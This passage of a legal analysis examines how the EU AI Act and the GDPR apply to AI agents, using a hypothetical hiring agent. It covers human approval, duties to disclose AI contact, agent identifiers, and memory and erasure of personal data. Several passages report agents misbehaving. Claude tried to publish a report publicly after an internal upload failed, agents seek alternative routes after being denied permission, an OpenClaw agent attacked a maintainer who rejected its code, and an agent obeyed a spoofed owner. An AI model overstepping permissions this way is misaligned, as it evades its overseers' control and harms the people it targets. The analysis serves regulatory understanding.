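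Nannini and colleagues propose that when an action awaits a person's approval, the system trace which planned steps depend on it and pause only those. For example, a recruitment agent may be unsure whether an applicant's Polish certificate counts as a forklift licence. While the recruiter checks, the agent can invite the four applicants who rank clearly higher, but it cannot fill the fifth interview slot, because the answer may determine who gets it. When the recruiter replies, the agent has to recheck the remaining steps, since the slot may no longer be free.

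A refusal also needs to cover more than one tool call. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative routes after a user denies permission, as their developers intended. Anthropic reports that, in its own offices, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. An automated check blocked the attempt. So if the recruiter refuses to let the agent email an applicant's employer, the system should also stop it from using the employer's contact form.

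It may help if the agent asks for approval earlier and less often. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with individual requests. The recruiter could approve the selection criteria first, then check the proposed shortlist and a sample of rejected CVs, instead of opening 155 nearly identical emails. The agent may still depart from an approved plan, so software has to check its later actions against the plan.

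Standards so far provide little guidance on systems in which several agents pass work to one another. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight, presupposes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. This description fits a ranking tool reasonably well, but not a multi-agent system.

### Whether Article 14 requires approval of each action

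Boundaries like these make sense only if the law allows an agent to take some actions without asking. Article 14 supports this reading. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to risk and autonomy, and paragraph 4 requires the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 contains a special rule requiring two people to confirm a biometric match, which would be odd if every high-risk system already needed a person's approval for each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Nannini and colleagues likewise conclude that approval in advance is necessary only where the risk assessment shows that the risk would be unacceptable without it.

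There is a good counterargument for irreversible actions. Paragraph 4(d) requires that the overseer can, where appropriate, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation". A recruiter who first sees a rejection after the applicant has read it can apologise, but cannot give back the time the applicant lost or undo their acceptance of another job. Paragraph 3 also calls for stronger oversight of more autonomous systems, so a provider cannot justify weaker oversight just by saying that its agent is designed to work alone.

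Article 14 is better read as allowing an agent to take some actions under supervision alone, while requiring a person to approve others. The hiring agent may search, draft and schedule while a recruiter supervises. Rejections should wait for a person's approval because they affect someone's livelihood and are hard to reverse. Data protection law separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. One approval can cover a whole shortlist if the recruiter can open each case and change the result.

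Whether such an approval is "effective", as paragraph 1 requires, depends on how recruiters use it. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises the Act for assuming almost superhuman overseers, and the experiments with approval prompts partly support that criticism. A provider that relies on approval should therefore test it with real recruiters before release, just as it tests the ranking. If recruiters miss most of the mistakes deliberately planted in the test, the provider has to change the design, since a warning about automation bias is unlikely to be enough.

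## Transparency: who must be told when an agent acts

The recruiter who oversees the hiring agent knows that it is software, but the applicants, referees and colleagues it deals with may not know this unless somebody tells them. The AI Act contains several duties to inform people, which bind different companies, protect different people and start on different dates. Writers on agents often conflate these duties under the term "transparency".

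### Four duties to inform

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer, here the supermarket chain, instructions that allow it to interpret the agent's output. The instructions must cover the agent's limitations and the oversight it needs. The article gives applicants no right to see them.

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI (paragraph 1). Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form (paragraph 2). Deployers who use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people must tell them (paragraph 3), and deployers must label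 deep fakes and some published texts (paragraph 4).

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers at work. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly harms their interests. They can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

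Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties in Articles 13 and 26 begin to apply to hiring in December 2027. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it covers little before then.

The duties to people outside the deployer all assume that there is an identifiable person to tell and, usually, an identifiable moment of contact at which to tell them. Article 50(5) makes this explicit by requiring the information at the latest at the "first interaction or exposure". A chatbot on a shop's website fits this assumption because the customer opens a window and starts typing. The hiring agent, however, contacts some people by email and others by telephone, and it affects many whom it never contacts.

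### What the Commission expects of agents

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50. The guidelines are not binding, but the authorities that enforce the article will probably follow them. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) highlights their specific wording on agents.

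Under paragraph 30, an interaction is a two-way exchange with a conversational or responsive character. A single message and reply can be enough, and the AI may start the exchange. The interaction must also be direct. If a customer-service employee uses an AI tool to help write to a customer, the customer is interacting with the employee, so Article 50(1) does not apply.

Paragraph 31 covers agents that deal with people while carrying out a task, such as making bookings, managing correspondence or negotiating contracts. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and identify "the person on whose behalf they are acting". When the hiring agent phones a referee, it would have to introduce itself as an AI system calling for the supermarket chain.

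The second half of that sentence is not in Article 50(1), which only requires that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines, on what a notice must contain, also mentions only that the other party is artificial. The European Commission justifies the addition by citing the need for accountability when someone delegates authority to an agent. This is a good reason, but a provider whose agent says only that it is an AI could argue in court that it has complied with the law.

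A provider often cannot know in advance whom its agent will interact with. In that case, the Commission wants the agent to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, and the provider to build this disclosure into the architecture as well as instruct the agent to make it. The architecture matters more because a model may not follow an instruction. The software company could have the email tool add a notice to every message and the telephone tool play a fixed sentence before the model speaks. It could also require the chain to enter the employer's name in a setting before the agent can send anything.

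This duty falls on the provider, although the deployer decides whom the agent contacts. The provider must ensure that people receive the notice throughout the system's life, whoever the deployer is. If it fails, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies). Article 50(1) does not require the chain to leave the notice in place. If the chain's IT department removes it because applicants find it cold, the chain may be ignoring the instructions for use, which deployers of high-risk systems must follow from December 2027. For a general office agent that is not high-risk, the provider has to rely on its contract or make the notice difficult to remove.

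Someone who uses an agent for purely private purposes is not a deployer, but the agent's provider still has to comply with Article 50(1). So if an applicant's personal agent emails the recruiter to ask about the warehouse job, it should identify itself as an AI. If the applicant asks a chatbot for a draft and sends the email personally, Article 50(1) does not require anyone to notify the recruiter.

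### When the use of AI is obvious

Article 50(1) makes an exception where the interaction with AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. Almost no doubt may remain, and the fact that most people know chatbots exist is not enough. The provider must also consider everyone likely to encounter the system, including children, older people and people with disabilities.

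The Commission includes an internal assistant for trained HR staff among its examples of obvious cases, so under this reading the recruiter would need no notice. Under paragraph 31, however, agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation, which is hard to reconcile with the example. Job applicants are a much more varied group, and a well-written email gives them few clues about whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the hiring agent's provider can hardly rely on the exception for them.

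One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission does not accept a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, an ambiguous label such as "assistant", or a general statement that services on a website use AI. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it.

### Which duties reach which people

The table shows the position once the high-risk rules apply to hiring, for four people whom the agent affects in different ways.

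| Person | Notice of contact with AI (Art. 50(1)) | Notice of a high-risk system (Art. 26) | Explanation (Art. 86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who gets the agent's email | Yes, unless a person properly reviewed and sent it | Yes | Yes, if rejected |
| Referee it telephones | Yes | No | No |
| Colleague whose calendar it changes | Perhaps, if the change invites a response | Probably not | No |
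| Applicant ranked lower who never hears from it | No | Yes | Yes, on request |

AI-written replies to a job applicant need no notice if the applicant's main human contacts have "properly reviewed and sent" them, but the European Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. A recruiter who approves 155 rejections in 40 seconds has not properly reviewed them. The applicant's right to a notice would then depend on how carefully the recruiter reviewed each email, which neither the applicant nor the provider can see. It is simpler to include the notice in every email the agent writes.

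Even when an agent sends a rejection from a no-reply address, there is probably an exchange, because the applicant submitted an application and the agent responded to it.

The referee has a clear right to know that the caller is an AI. The agent must say so in words at the start of the call, because a distinctive tone alone is not enough. But the AI Act does not require anyone to tell the referee that their answers may move a former colleague from fourth place to thirtieth, since Articles 26(11) and 86 do not apply when nobody is making a decision about the referee.

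If the agent moves a warehouse supervisor's Tuesday meeting to make room for an interview, the guidelines leave it unclear whether the agent has interacted with the supervisor. They include actions in a virtual environment that people can perceive and actions that elicit a response, but they also require a two-way exchange. A calendar invitation that the supervisor can accept or decline looks like an interaction. If the agent silently changes the entry, there is no exchange, and the supervisor may assume that the recruiter did it. Article 26(7) is of little help because the agent is not assessing the supervisor, though it would protect a shop employee who applies for the warehouse manager post. The practical solution is to give the agent its own account, so that the calendar shows that the agent made the change.

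The applicant in fortieth place may have lost more than any of the others, but Article 50(1) does not apply because the agent never contacts them. Under Article 26(11), the employer must notify this applicant without being asked. The article does not specify when, but the application form is an obvious place for the notice. The Commission allows employers to combine this notice with the one under Article 50. A short paragraph on the form could therefore state that an AI system ranks applications and may email applicants and telephone their referees, and tell applicants how to ask for an explanation.

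The assumption that there will be a moment of contact holds even less well for people who have not applied. The agent might search the candidate database and rank 3,000 people who sought other jobs at the chain two years ago. The chain can identify them and has their addresses, but it has no occasion to write to the 2,995 whom the agent passed over. If they count as subject to the system, the chain has to contact them solely to give the notice. Many would be puzzled to learn that software had rejected them for a job they had never heard of. The chain could avoid most of this by telling people, when they first apply, that the agent may consider them for later vacancies.

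An explanation under Article 86 can be far more useful than a notice. If the chain explains that the agent found no forklift licence, the applicant can reply that it is on the second page of the CV. But people will rarely ask for an explanation unless they know that a high-risk system was involved, so the right depends heavily on the notice under Article 26(11). The quality of the explanation depends on the chain's logs and on what the provider disclosed under Article 13, because a chain that knows only the final ranking can't explain much.

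The AI Act gives the applicant in fortieth place neither of these protections until December 2027, and the exemption for agents already on the market may still apply after that. Article 50(1) has no such exemption.

### Whether the duty covers everyone an agent affects

The transparency duty does not necessarily cover everyone an agent's actions affect, even though an agent can harm people it never contacts. Nannini and colleagues identify transparency across chains of actions involving several parties as a specific compliance problem for agents. They want providers to draw up a full inventory of what the agent does, which data and systems it uses, and whom it affects.

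But Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure notice only to people who interact directly with the system, not to everyone in such an inventory. A separate rule, Article 26(11), covers people subject to a system's decisions, and it applies only to the uses in Annex III. If Article 50(1) covered everyone affected, the provider of an ordinary office agent would have to ensure that people whose names merely appear in a spreadsheet are told, and the limit in Article 26(11) would lose much of its purpose.

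The purpose of Article 50 supports a somewhat wider reading, but not one that covers everybody. The European Commission describes the aim of paragraph 1 as helping people make informed decisions about a system's outputs and judge how far to trust them. This reasoning applies to the supervisor who mistakes a silent calendar change for the recruiter's work, but not to the applicant ranked fortieth, who has seen no output and has formed no mistaken belief about its author. That applicant needs to know that there was a ranking and how to challenge it, which Articles 26 and 86 cover.

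The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend is still worth making, because a provider cannot design notices without knowing where its agent might interact with people. Their own overview of agent types shows how easily a transparency duty can be missed. Its entry for recruitment agents mentions rejection emails and screening by chat, and lists the high-risk rules and data protection law, but omits Article 50. A company relying on this entry alone would overlook the AI Act's transparency duties that are already in force.

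Anyone with grounds to believe that a provider or deployer has breached Article 50 can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they had no contact with the agent. The right to complain is therefore wider than the right to be told, but it is of limited use to people who do not know that an agent was involved.

### Marks that software can read

Machine-readable marking is a separate duty with its own deadlines. Systems that came onto the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that older systems had until 2 December 2026, so the transitional period has just ended. Providers do not have to mark content their systems generated before August.

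For agents, the duty covers generated content that people will perceive. The European Commission excludes intermediate reasoning, web requests and messages between agents that no person sees. No mark is necessary when the extractor copies "forklift licence: yes" into a database field. A written summary of the CV for the recruiter does need one, because the Commission treats AI-generated summaries as new content. The exemption for internal business output does not apply, because it covers only strictly technical output and the summary describes someone's career.

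The European Commission published the final code of practice on marking AI-generated content on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must show another way that their marks work, and can expect more questions.

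Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), most content that can spread online must be marked in two ways, with digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and with an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which can be a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

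Very short text is exempt, and the code expressly requires a watermark for plain text of more than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Many rejection emails are shorter than that. Applicants may be unable to check longer emails for a watermark. Watermarks in plain text are less reliable, so signatories may restrict the detection tool to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Marking may help these experts trace large volumes of synthetic text, but it does little for an individual applicant, who needs a notice in plain words. The Commission agrees that an invisible mark cannot replace such a notice.

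The marks also do not show who used the system. The code encourages signatories to record the name of the AI system, its provider and the time of generation, but not the name of the user. Paragraph 94 of the guidelines states that marking focuses on how content was created, "not on who created the content". For data protection reasons, providers should not process information about the creator for marking.

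### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for operating personal AI agents, published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer knew that the author was an AI agent, but could not tell from this who was running it, what instructions it had, or who was answerable for the post.

Article 50 did not yet apply, and it would have changed little. The article covers open-source AI systems, but components for building them are exempt, so a provider would first have to establish which it had released. If the software counted as an AI system, its provider would have to design it to disclose that it was an AI, which the maintainer already knew.

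The labelling duty for published text would have been no more helpful. It binds only deployers, which excludes someone who runs an agent purely as a hobby. It also covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and an attack on a volunteer may not qualify. Where the duty applies, the deployer must disclose that the text is artificial but need not name anyone.

A deployer can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission then wants the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or office to be publicly available. A newspaper that checks an AI-written article therefore has to provide a contact, while a website that publishes unchecked articles only has to label them, even though people defamed by unchecked articles probably need a contact more.

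The Commission expects agents to disclose whom they act for, which comes closest to what the maintainer needed. But the developer of downloadable software cannot easily tell whether a user has entered a real name. The agent could also name its principal in an exchange with the maintainer but leave the name out of a later blog post, which may not count as an interaction.

### Agent identifiers and signed messages

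Proposed agent identifiers are meant to link an agent's actions to someone answerable for them. The European Commission's guidelines mention them as one way to make disclosure verifiable. The Commission suggests, but does not require, storing attestations of an agent's identity and authorisations in EU Digital Identity Wallets, which are official apps for proving facts about oneself, or in the proposed European Business Wallets.

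In the simplest version, the agent shows a number wherever it acts, and a register links that number to the agent's operator. With the number, the maintainer could have reported the agent, blocked it on other platforms and found out whether it had attacked anyone else. The register could have forwarded a complaint to the operator without revealing the operator's name.

A number is easy to copy, so an agent could also sign its messages. The agent's software calculates a signature from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if anyone has changed the message. A referee who receives a written request for personal information could verify that it came from the supermarket chain's agent rather than a fraudster, and an applicant could later prove what the agent had written.

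An attestation adds information about the agent's authority. The chain, or a body that has checked the chain's identity, signs a statement that this key belongs to the chain's agent and that the agent may arrange interviews but not offer jobs. An applicant who gets a job offer from the agent would know to confirm it with a person before resigning from their current job, and which company to hold responsible.

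Spoofing remains a problem even with good cryptography. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, one agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name, and people are likely to make the same mistake with an agent that has a familiar name and logo. Thieves can also steal signing keys. An agent following a hidden instruction in a CV will sign its messages as usual, so a valid signature shows which agent sent a message but not who caused it to do so. The signature also doesn't prove that an AI wrote the text, since a person could write an attack, have an agent sign it and blame the software.

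The larger gap is that someone who wants to stay anonymous can run an agent without an identifier and let it post through an ordinary user account. Identifiers would help mainly if platforms required them from agents and could also detect agents passed off as people, which is difficult.

Privacy is a stronger objection for individuals than for companies. A supermarket chain has no good reason to hide that an agent is acting for it. But someone whose agent asks several clinics about an HIV test may not want to give a name, and an identifier that stays the same everywhere would let companies combine their records of that person. The agent could use a different identifier for each recipient, while the issuer keeps the real name and releases it only to a court or authority. The maintainer could then have reached the operator, but only slowly, and the issuer would hold a list that attackers would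 want to steal.

More disclosure can also mean that people read less of it. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", and the coding-agent users who approve almost every permission prompt suggest that repeated messages can become routine. If every email began with the agent's number, operator, powers and complaints address, recipients would soon ignore those details too. Most of this information does not need to be visible. The recipient could see one line, such as "AI system writing for" followed by the employer's name, and open the rest when something has gone wrong. The email program could check the signature automatically and show a warning only if the check fails.

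Identifiers would still do nothing for the applicant in fortieth place, because the agent never sends that person a message to sign.

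## Personal data in an agent's memory

An applicant who learns that an agent handled their application can ask what it has stored about them and ask for some of it to be deleted. Both rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it already covers the hiring agent, even before December 2027.

Suppose an applicant for the warehouse manager post emails to move her interview because she has dialysis on Tuesday mornings. The agent books another day and stores the note "not free Tuesdays, dialysis". She doesn't get the job. Three months later she applies to become a shift supervisor, and the agent retrieves the note while ranking the applicants. The new job includes early shifts, and the agent ranks her lower than it would have without the note.

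### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 10 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to have management practices for their training, validation and testing data, which for personal data must cover "the original purpose of the data collection". Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the article rests on the assumption that data is collected at identifiable moments for defined purposes. The GDPR principle does too.

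The premise held when the applicant's email arrived, because the agent needed the information to rebook an interview, but it failed when the agent stored the note without recording what it was for. Agents commonly search their memory for text that seems relevant to the current task, so an agent filling a job with early shifts could retrieve a note about someone's availability.

The GDPR's compatibility test depends partly on how sensitive the data is and how the new use affects the person. Both factors count heavily against the supermarket chain, even though rebooking and ranking are arguably both part of recruitment. Article 9 also prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. An employer may well have an exception for accommodating a medical appointment, but it would struggle to find one for ranking.

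The chain never asked about her health, but Article 9 may still apply to the note. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has published draft guidelines on web scraping. According to Europrivacy, a certification scheme that republishes the board's news, the EDPB sees no general exemption from Article 9 for sensitive data collected incidentally. The guidelines concern scraping, so they apply to the note only by analogy. An agent can also infer sensitive facts that nobody mentioned. Nannini and colleagues give the example of scheduling patterns that correlate with religious observance.

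The AI Act adds little protection here. It defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and notes that an agent merely stores do not fit that definition. So Article 10 probably does not cover the dialysis note unless the provider later trains or tests a model with it. Nannini and colleagues want providers to have a procedure for deciding when records of an agent's interactions become training data. Gardhouse and colleagues see a wider gap, because the Act requires continuous risk management but most of its data governance rules apply before release. The GDPR fills much of this gap because its purpose limitation rule applies to every later use of the data.

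The GDPR is harder to apply to an agent without a narrow job. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, sees a fundamental challenge to the law's assumptions about consent and purpose. The UK regulator, the ICO, warned in January 2026 that organisations may define purposes too broadly to accommodate open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "helping staff with office work" would permit almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same difficulty about data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires these before high-risk processing, and they work best when the organisation can list its uses of data in advance. The chain can list them for a hiring agent, but for a general office agent it may have to write a separate assessment for each sensitive use and block the others.

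### The Spanish guidance

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published in February 2026, treats an agent as a means of processing data, not as a purpose in itself. The controller is therefore still whoever decides why and how to process personal data, so the supermarket chain remains the controller however independently its agent acts.

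Other companies' roles depend on what they do with the data. The AEPD suggests asking what a company's role would be if a person did the same task without an agent. The software company that hosts the hiring agent is a processor, meaning it handles data on the chain's behalf. A translation service that receives an applicant's reference letter is normally a processor too. A website that only supplies bus times has no role under the GDPR, provided it can't link the request to a person. A company that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller.

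The chain has to document these data flows and check whether its suppliers reuse the data, for example to retrain models. It also needs a contract with each processor under Article 28 of the GDPR. When the agent finds a translation service during a run, the missing contract is therefore a problem under current law as well as under the AI Act's future rules on suppliers.

The AEPD distinguishes four kinds of working memory. For the hiring agent, they could look like this:

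| Memory | Example | Where the agent may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | "Warehouse managers need a forklift licence" | All relevant tasks |
| Type of processing | "Send interview invitations by email" | Recruitment only |
| Individual case | "Not free on Tuesday mornings" | This applicant, this vacancy |
| User | "This recruiter prefers short emails" | Drafting for this recruiter, not ranking |

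Designs range from a single store holding all of this, from which the agent selects what to use, to memory that the provider separates by type of processing, case and user. The AEPD leaves the degree of separation to the controller, but warns that a shared store can bring one person's data into another person's case. It also questions whether an agent that learns from past cases needs the personal data in them. The hiring agent could record that applicants often ask to move interviews without recording who asked or why.

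The AEPD recommends fixed retention periods for each category of data, automatic expiry of unused entries, and an option to switch off persistent memory for sensitive subtasks. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored. The guidance doesn't specify how long the retention periods should be, so the organisations responsible for the agent still have to choose and justify their own.

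The AEPD also adopts Meta's rule of two for agent security as a minimum safeguard. In its example of an agent that answers emails, the AEPD counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as automatic actions, which makes the rule stricter for agents with memory. A hiring agent that reads CVs, searches the candidate database and writes its own notes has all three risky properties even if it never sends an email. The AEPD stresses that the rule concerns only security, and that a controller must also consider whether data is accurate, up to date and necessary. For example, an agent could satisfy the rule and still rank someone based on a three-month-old remark about dialysis.

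### The Dutch warning and later statements

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. A Dutch parliamentary paper available through 1848 cites the warning and describes how accounts could be taken over and private data exposed when an autonomous assistant has broad access to apps and information sources. Separating memory by purpose also limits this danger, because an attacker who gets into one store does not automatically get into the others.

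Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies, so its later statements matter. In September, it expected more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), issued on 4 December, concerned several companies that had planned to train models on private messages their agents could access. The DPC told them that this would violate the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It was also concerned about people who write to someone who uses an agent without knowing that software may read their messages.

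An applicant who emails a recruiter is in roughly that position. But the statement is only about training, so the commitments do not prevent an agent from storing a message in its memory and reusing it the following week.

The EDPB and the European Commission may provide more general guidance. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) said the two bodies would issue joint guidelines in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

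### An erasure request, step by step

Suppose the applicant asks the chain to erase everything the agent has stored about her health. The chain normally has one month to respond, and the software company has to help as its processor. The AEPD expects memory and logs to support such requests by design. Deleting the original note is only the first step:

1. **Raw memory entries.** The chain searches for her name and applicant number and deletes the note. If the agent wrote only "the dialysis applicant can't do Tuesdays", this search will miss it, so the program should attach an applicant number to every note when the agent writes it. The software company can verify this deletion by querying the store directly.
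2. **Summaries.** Agents often condense old notes to save space. A summary might now read "two recent applicants had medical restrictions on early shifts". The chain can find it reliably only if the program recorded which notes went into which summary. It can then delete the summary and generate a new one from the remaining notes.
3. **Search indexes.** To search by meaning, the program may store a numerical representation of each note in a vector database. The law firm Freeths' *The autonomous governance frontier* describes removing specific data points from such a database as technically difficult without harming the agent's usefulness. That seems too pessimistic for separate notes, which the program can usually delete by number if it has kept track of them. Some databases only hide a deleted entry at first and remove it when they rebuild the index, so an empty search result does not prove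 that the data has gone.
4. **Copies held by tools.** The calendar may contain "moved because of dialysis", and the mail server still has her original email. The chain can check its own systems. For outside services it usually has to rely on a written confirmation, perhaps backed by a right to audit. A service that the agent found by itself may not even know whom to answer.
5. **Logs, snapshots and backups.** These may contain the note many times over. A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the program typically sends the context again each time. If the note was in the context for ten runs of 20 calls each, a log of full model inputs holds 200 copies. Restoring an old backup would also bring the note back, unless the company keeps a list of deleted note numbers and applies it again.

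Deleting all these copies does not change the weights of a model that the provider has already trained on the note. The easiest solution is not to train models on an agent's memory.

Asking the agent whether it remembers the dialysis is a poor check, because it may fail to retrieve a note that still exists. A better test of the erasure procedure is to create a fictitious applicant with an invented illness, let the agent process the application, request erasure and then search every store for the illness. The search would reveal forgotten copies, but it would miss a summary that had replaced the illness with "health problems", and it can't cover another company's servers.

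The same search is needed when an applicant asks for a copy of their data. The AEPD notes that users' prompts may fall under the right of access, so a recruiter who types "leave out the one with the kidney problem" may have to explain that instruction to the applicant.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

If the applicant instead wanted to prove that the agent ranked her lower because of her illness, she would need the note and a record that the agent had read it. Logs for reconstructing decisions and snapshots for detecting drift are useful because they preserve what memory contained, but data minimisation requires the chain to hold no more personal data than it needs. Nannini and colleagues want logs that can be used to explain an agent's decisions but do not become a surveillance system. The AEPD likewise treats logs as both a safeguard and a danger, particularly when one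 model serves several departments and its log collects data from all of them.

The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. From December 2027, the chain can cite its AI Act duty to keep logs for at least six months, although data protection law can override that duty. Until then, it would have to rely mainly on possible legal claims. Neither reason would justify leaving the note where the agent can use it again.

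Separate stores therefore resolve much of the conflict. The program can delete the note from working memory and keep one encrypted copy in an evidence store that the agent cannot read. The log then records only that the agent read note 217. This replaces 200 copies of the note's text with one, and when the chain deletes that copy, the number in the log no longer leads to any health information. The AEPD similarly recommends that shared components, such as the language model, log little more than the origin and type of each request.

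Pseudonyms help too, with the evidence store using a code instead of the applicant's name and someone outside the recruitment team holding the key. The EDPB's 2025 guidelines treat pseudonymisation as a safeguard, according to Europrivacy, but pseudonymised data is still personal data. Replacing the name does little to protect the applicant's identity if the text mentions dialysis on Tuesdays and only one applicant fits.

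Retention periods then depend on what each record is for. One possible schedule, with illustrative periods, is:

| Record | Can the agent read it? | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on an applicant's availability | Yes, for that vacancy | Until the post is filled |
| Recruiters' preferences | Yes, but not for ranking | 12 months after last use |
| Logs and evidence copies of notes | No | Six months, longer during a dispute |
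| Weekly snapshots without applicants' data | No | Until the next full assessment |
| Selection rates for large groups | No | Several years |

If the snapshots included notes about applicants, each erasure would alter an old snapshot, and the provider could no longer replay exactly what the agent knew in January. But without those notes, the provider can't use the snapshots to check whether the notes changed the rankings. This matters less if the program deletes the notes when the post is filled, because few accumulate. A general office agent can't rely on such early deletion, because it is supposed to remember people for years.

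### When a ranking counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job applicant can be such a decision, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Some uses of an agent don't involve a decision of this kind, such as the AEPD's example of an agent that sends employees summaries of events that match their interests.

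Since the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, it is much harder to argue that a hiring agent falls outside Article 22 because a recruiter clicks "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

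The hiring agent's ranking has much the same effect if the recruiter routinely accepts it. If the recruiter approves 155 rejections in 40 seconds, the ranking would be hard to describe as mere preparation for a human decision.

A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove that the recruiter is accepting the ranking without real review, since the ranking may be good. Better evidence is whether the recruiter opened the CVs, had time to consider them, and ever changed the result. The AEPD's criteria for human intervention are similar, and also include whether the reviewer is free from pressure to accept the result.

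Even careful review may cover only some applicants. Suppose the recruiter reads the ten highest-ranked CVs closely and chooses five people to interview. A human has decided on those ten, but the other 150 applicants were rejected because of the ranking alone. The recruiter would have to be meaningfully involved in those rejections as well. It is uncertain whether checking the borderline cases and a sample of the rest would be enough, because the remaining applicants would still get no individual review.

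It is also unclear whether the judgment applies when a recruiter examines each case but gives the ranking great weight. The words "draws strongly" could cover this. However, the score in the Court's case almost always decided the outcome, and a recruiter who regularly departs from the ranking has a good argument that the decision is not solely automated.

If Article 22 applies, the automated decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent. Consent is doubtful when refusing might mean not getting the job. The chain could argue that it can't otherwise process 50,000 applications a year, but it would have to explain why less automation would not work. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let applicants obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the result. The conditions for health data are stricter, so a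 solely automated ranking that uses the dialysis note would almost certainly be unlawful without her explicit consent.

The software company's position differs somewhat from SCHUFA's. If the company runs the agent only on the chain's instructions, the chain is the controller and is responsible for the decision. If the company also combines applicants' data from several employers into its own scores, it begins to resemble a credit agency, and applicants may be able to hold it directly responsible under Article 22.

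The UK, by contrast, relaxed some of its restrictions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, according to the law firm Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. The same ranking may therefore be subject to different limits in the chain's British and Irish shops.

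## How the rules would have to change

The company that makes the hiring agent can solve some of its legal problems alone, for example by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools or keeping recruiters' preferences out of the ranking. It cannot decide how much drift counts as foreseen under the law, make a translation service disclose its error rate, or give a regulator more engineers. Those changes need standards, guidance or legislation, and people who have studied the Act disagree about how much of each is needed.

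### Four positions

The European Commission sees the least need for change, because it thinks the Act's definitions already cover agents. It highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. It will consider a strategy for the risks of agents only "if need be".

Nannini and colleagues think the Act's requirements can work if providers collect evidence while the agent runs and standards specify what evidence is enough. They set out a twelve-step procedure, from deciding how many AI systems a product contains to watching for drift after release. A provider need not solve every technical problem before release, but for each unsolved problem it must have identified the risk, documented a remedy, and set up monitoring to detect when the remedy is not enough. Nannini and colleagues also find that the draft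 standards deal substantively with only two of the five categories of threat that Kim and colleagues distinguish, namely prompt injection and excessive privileges.

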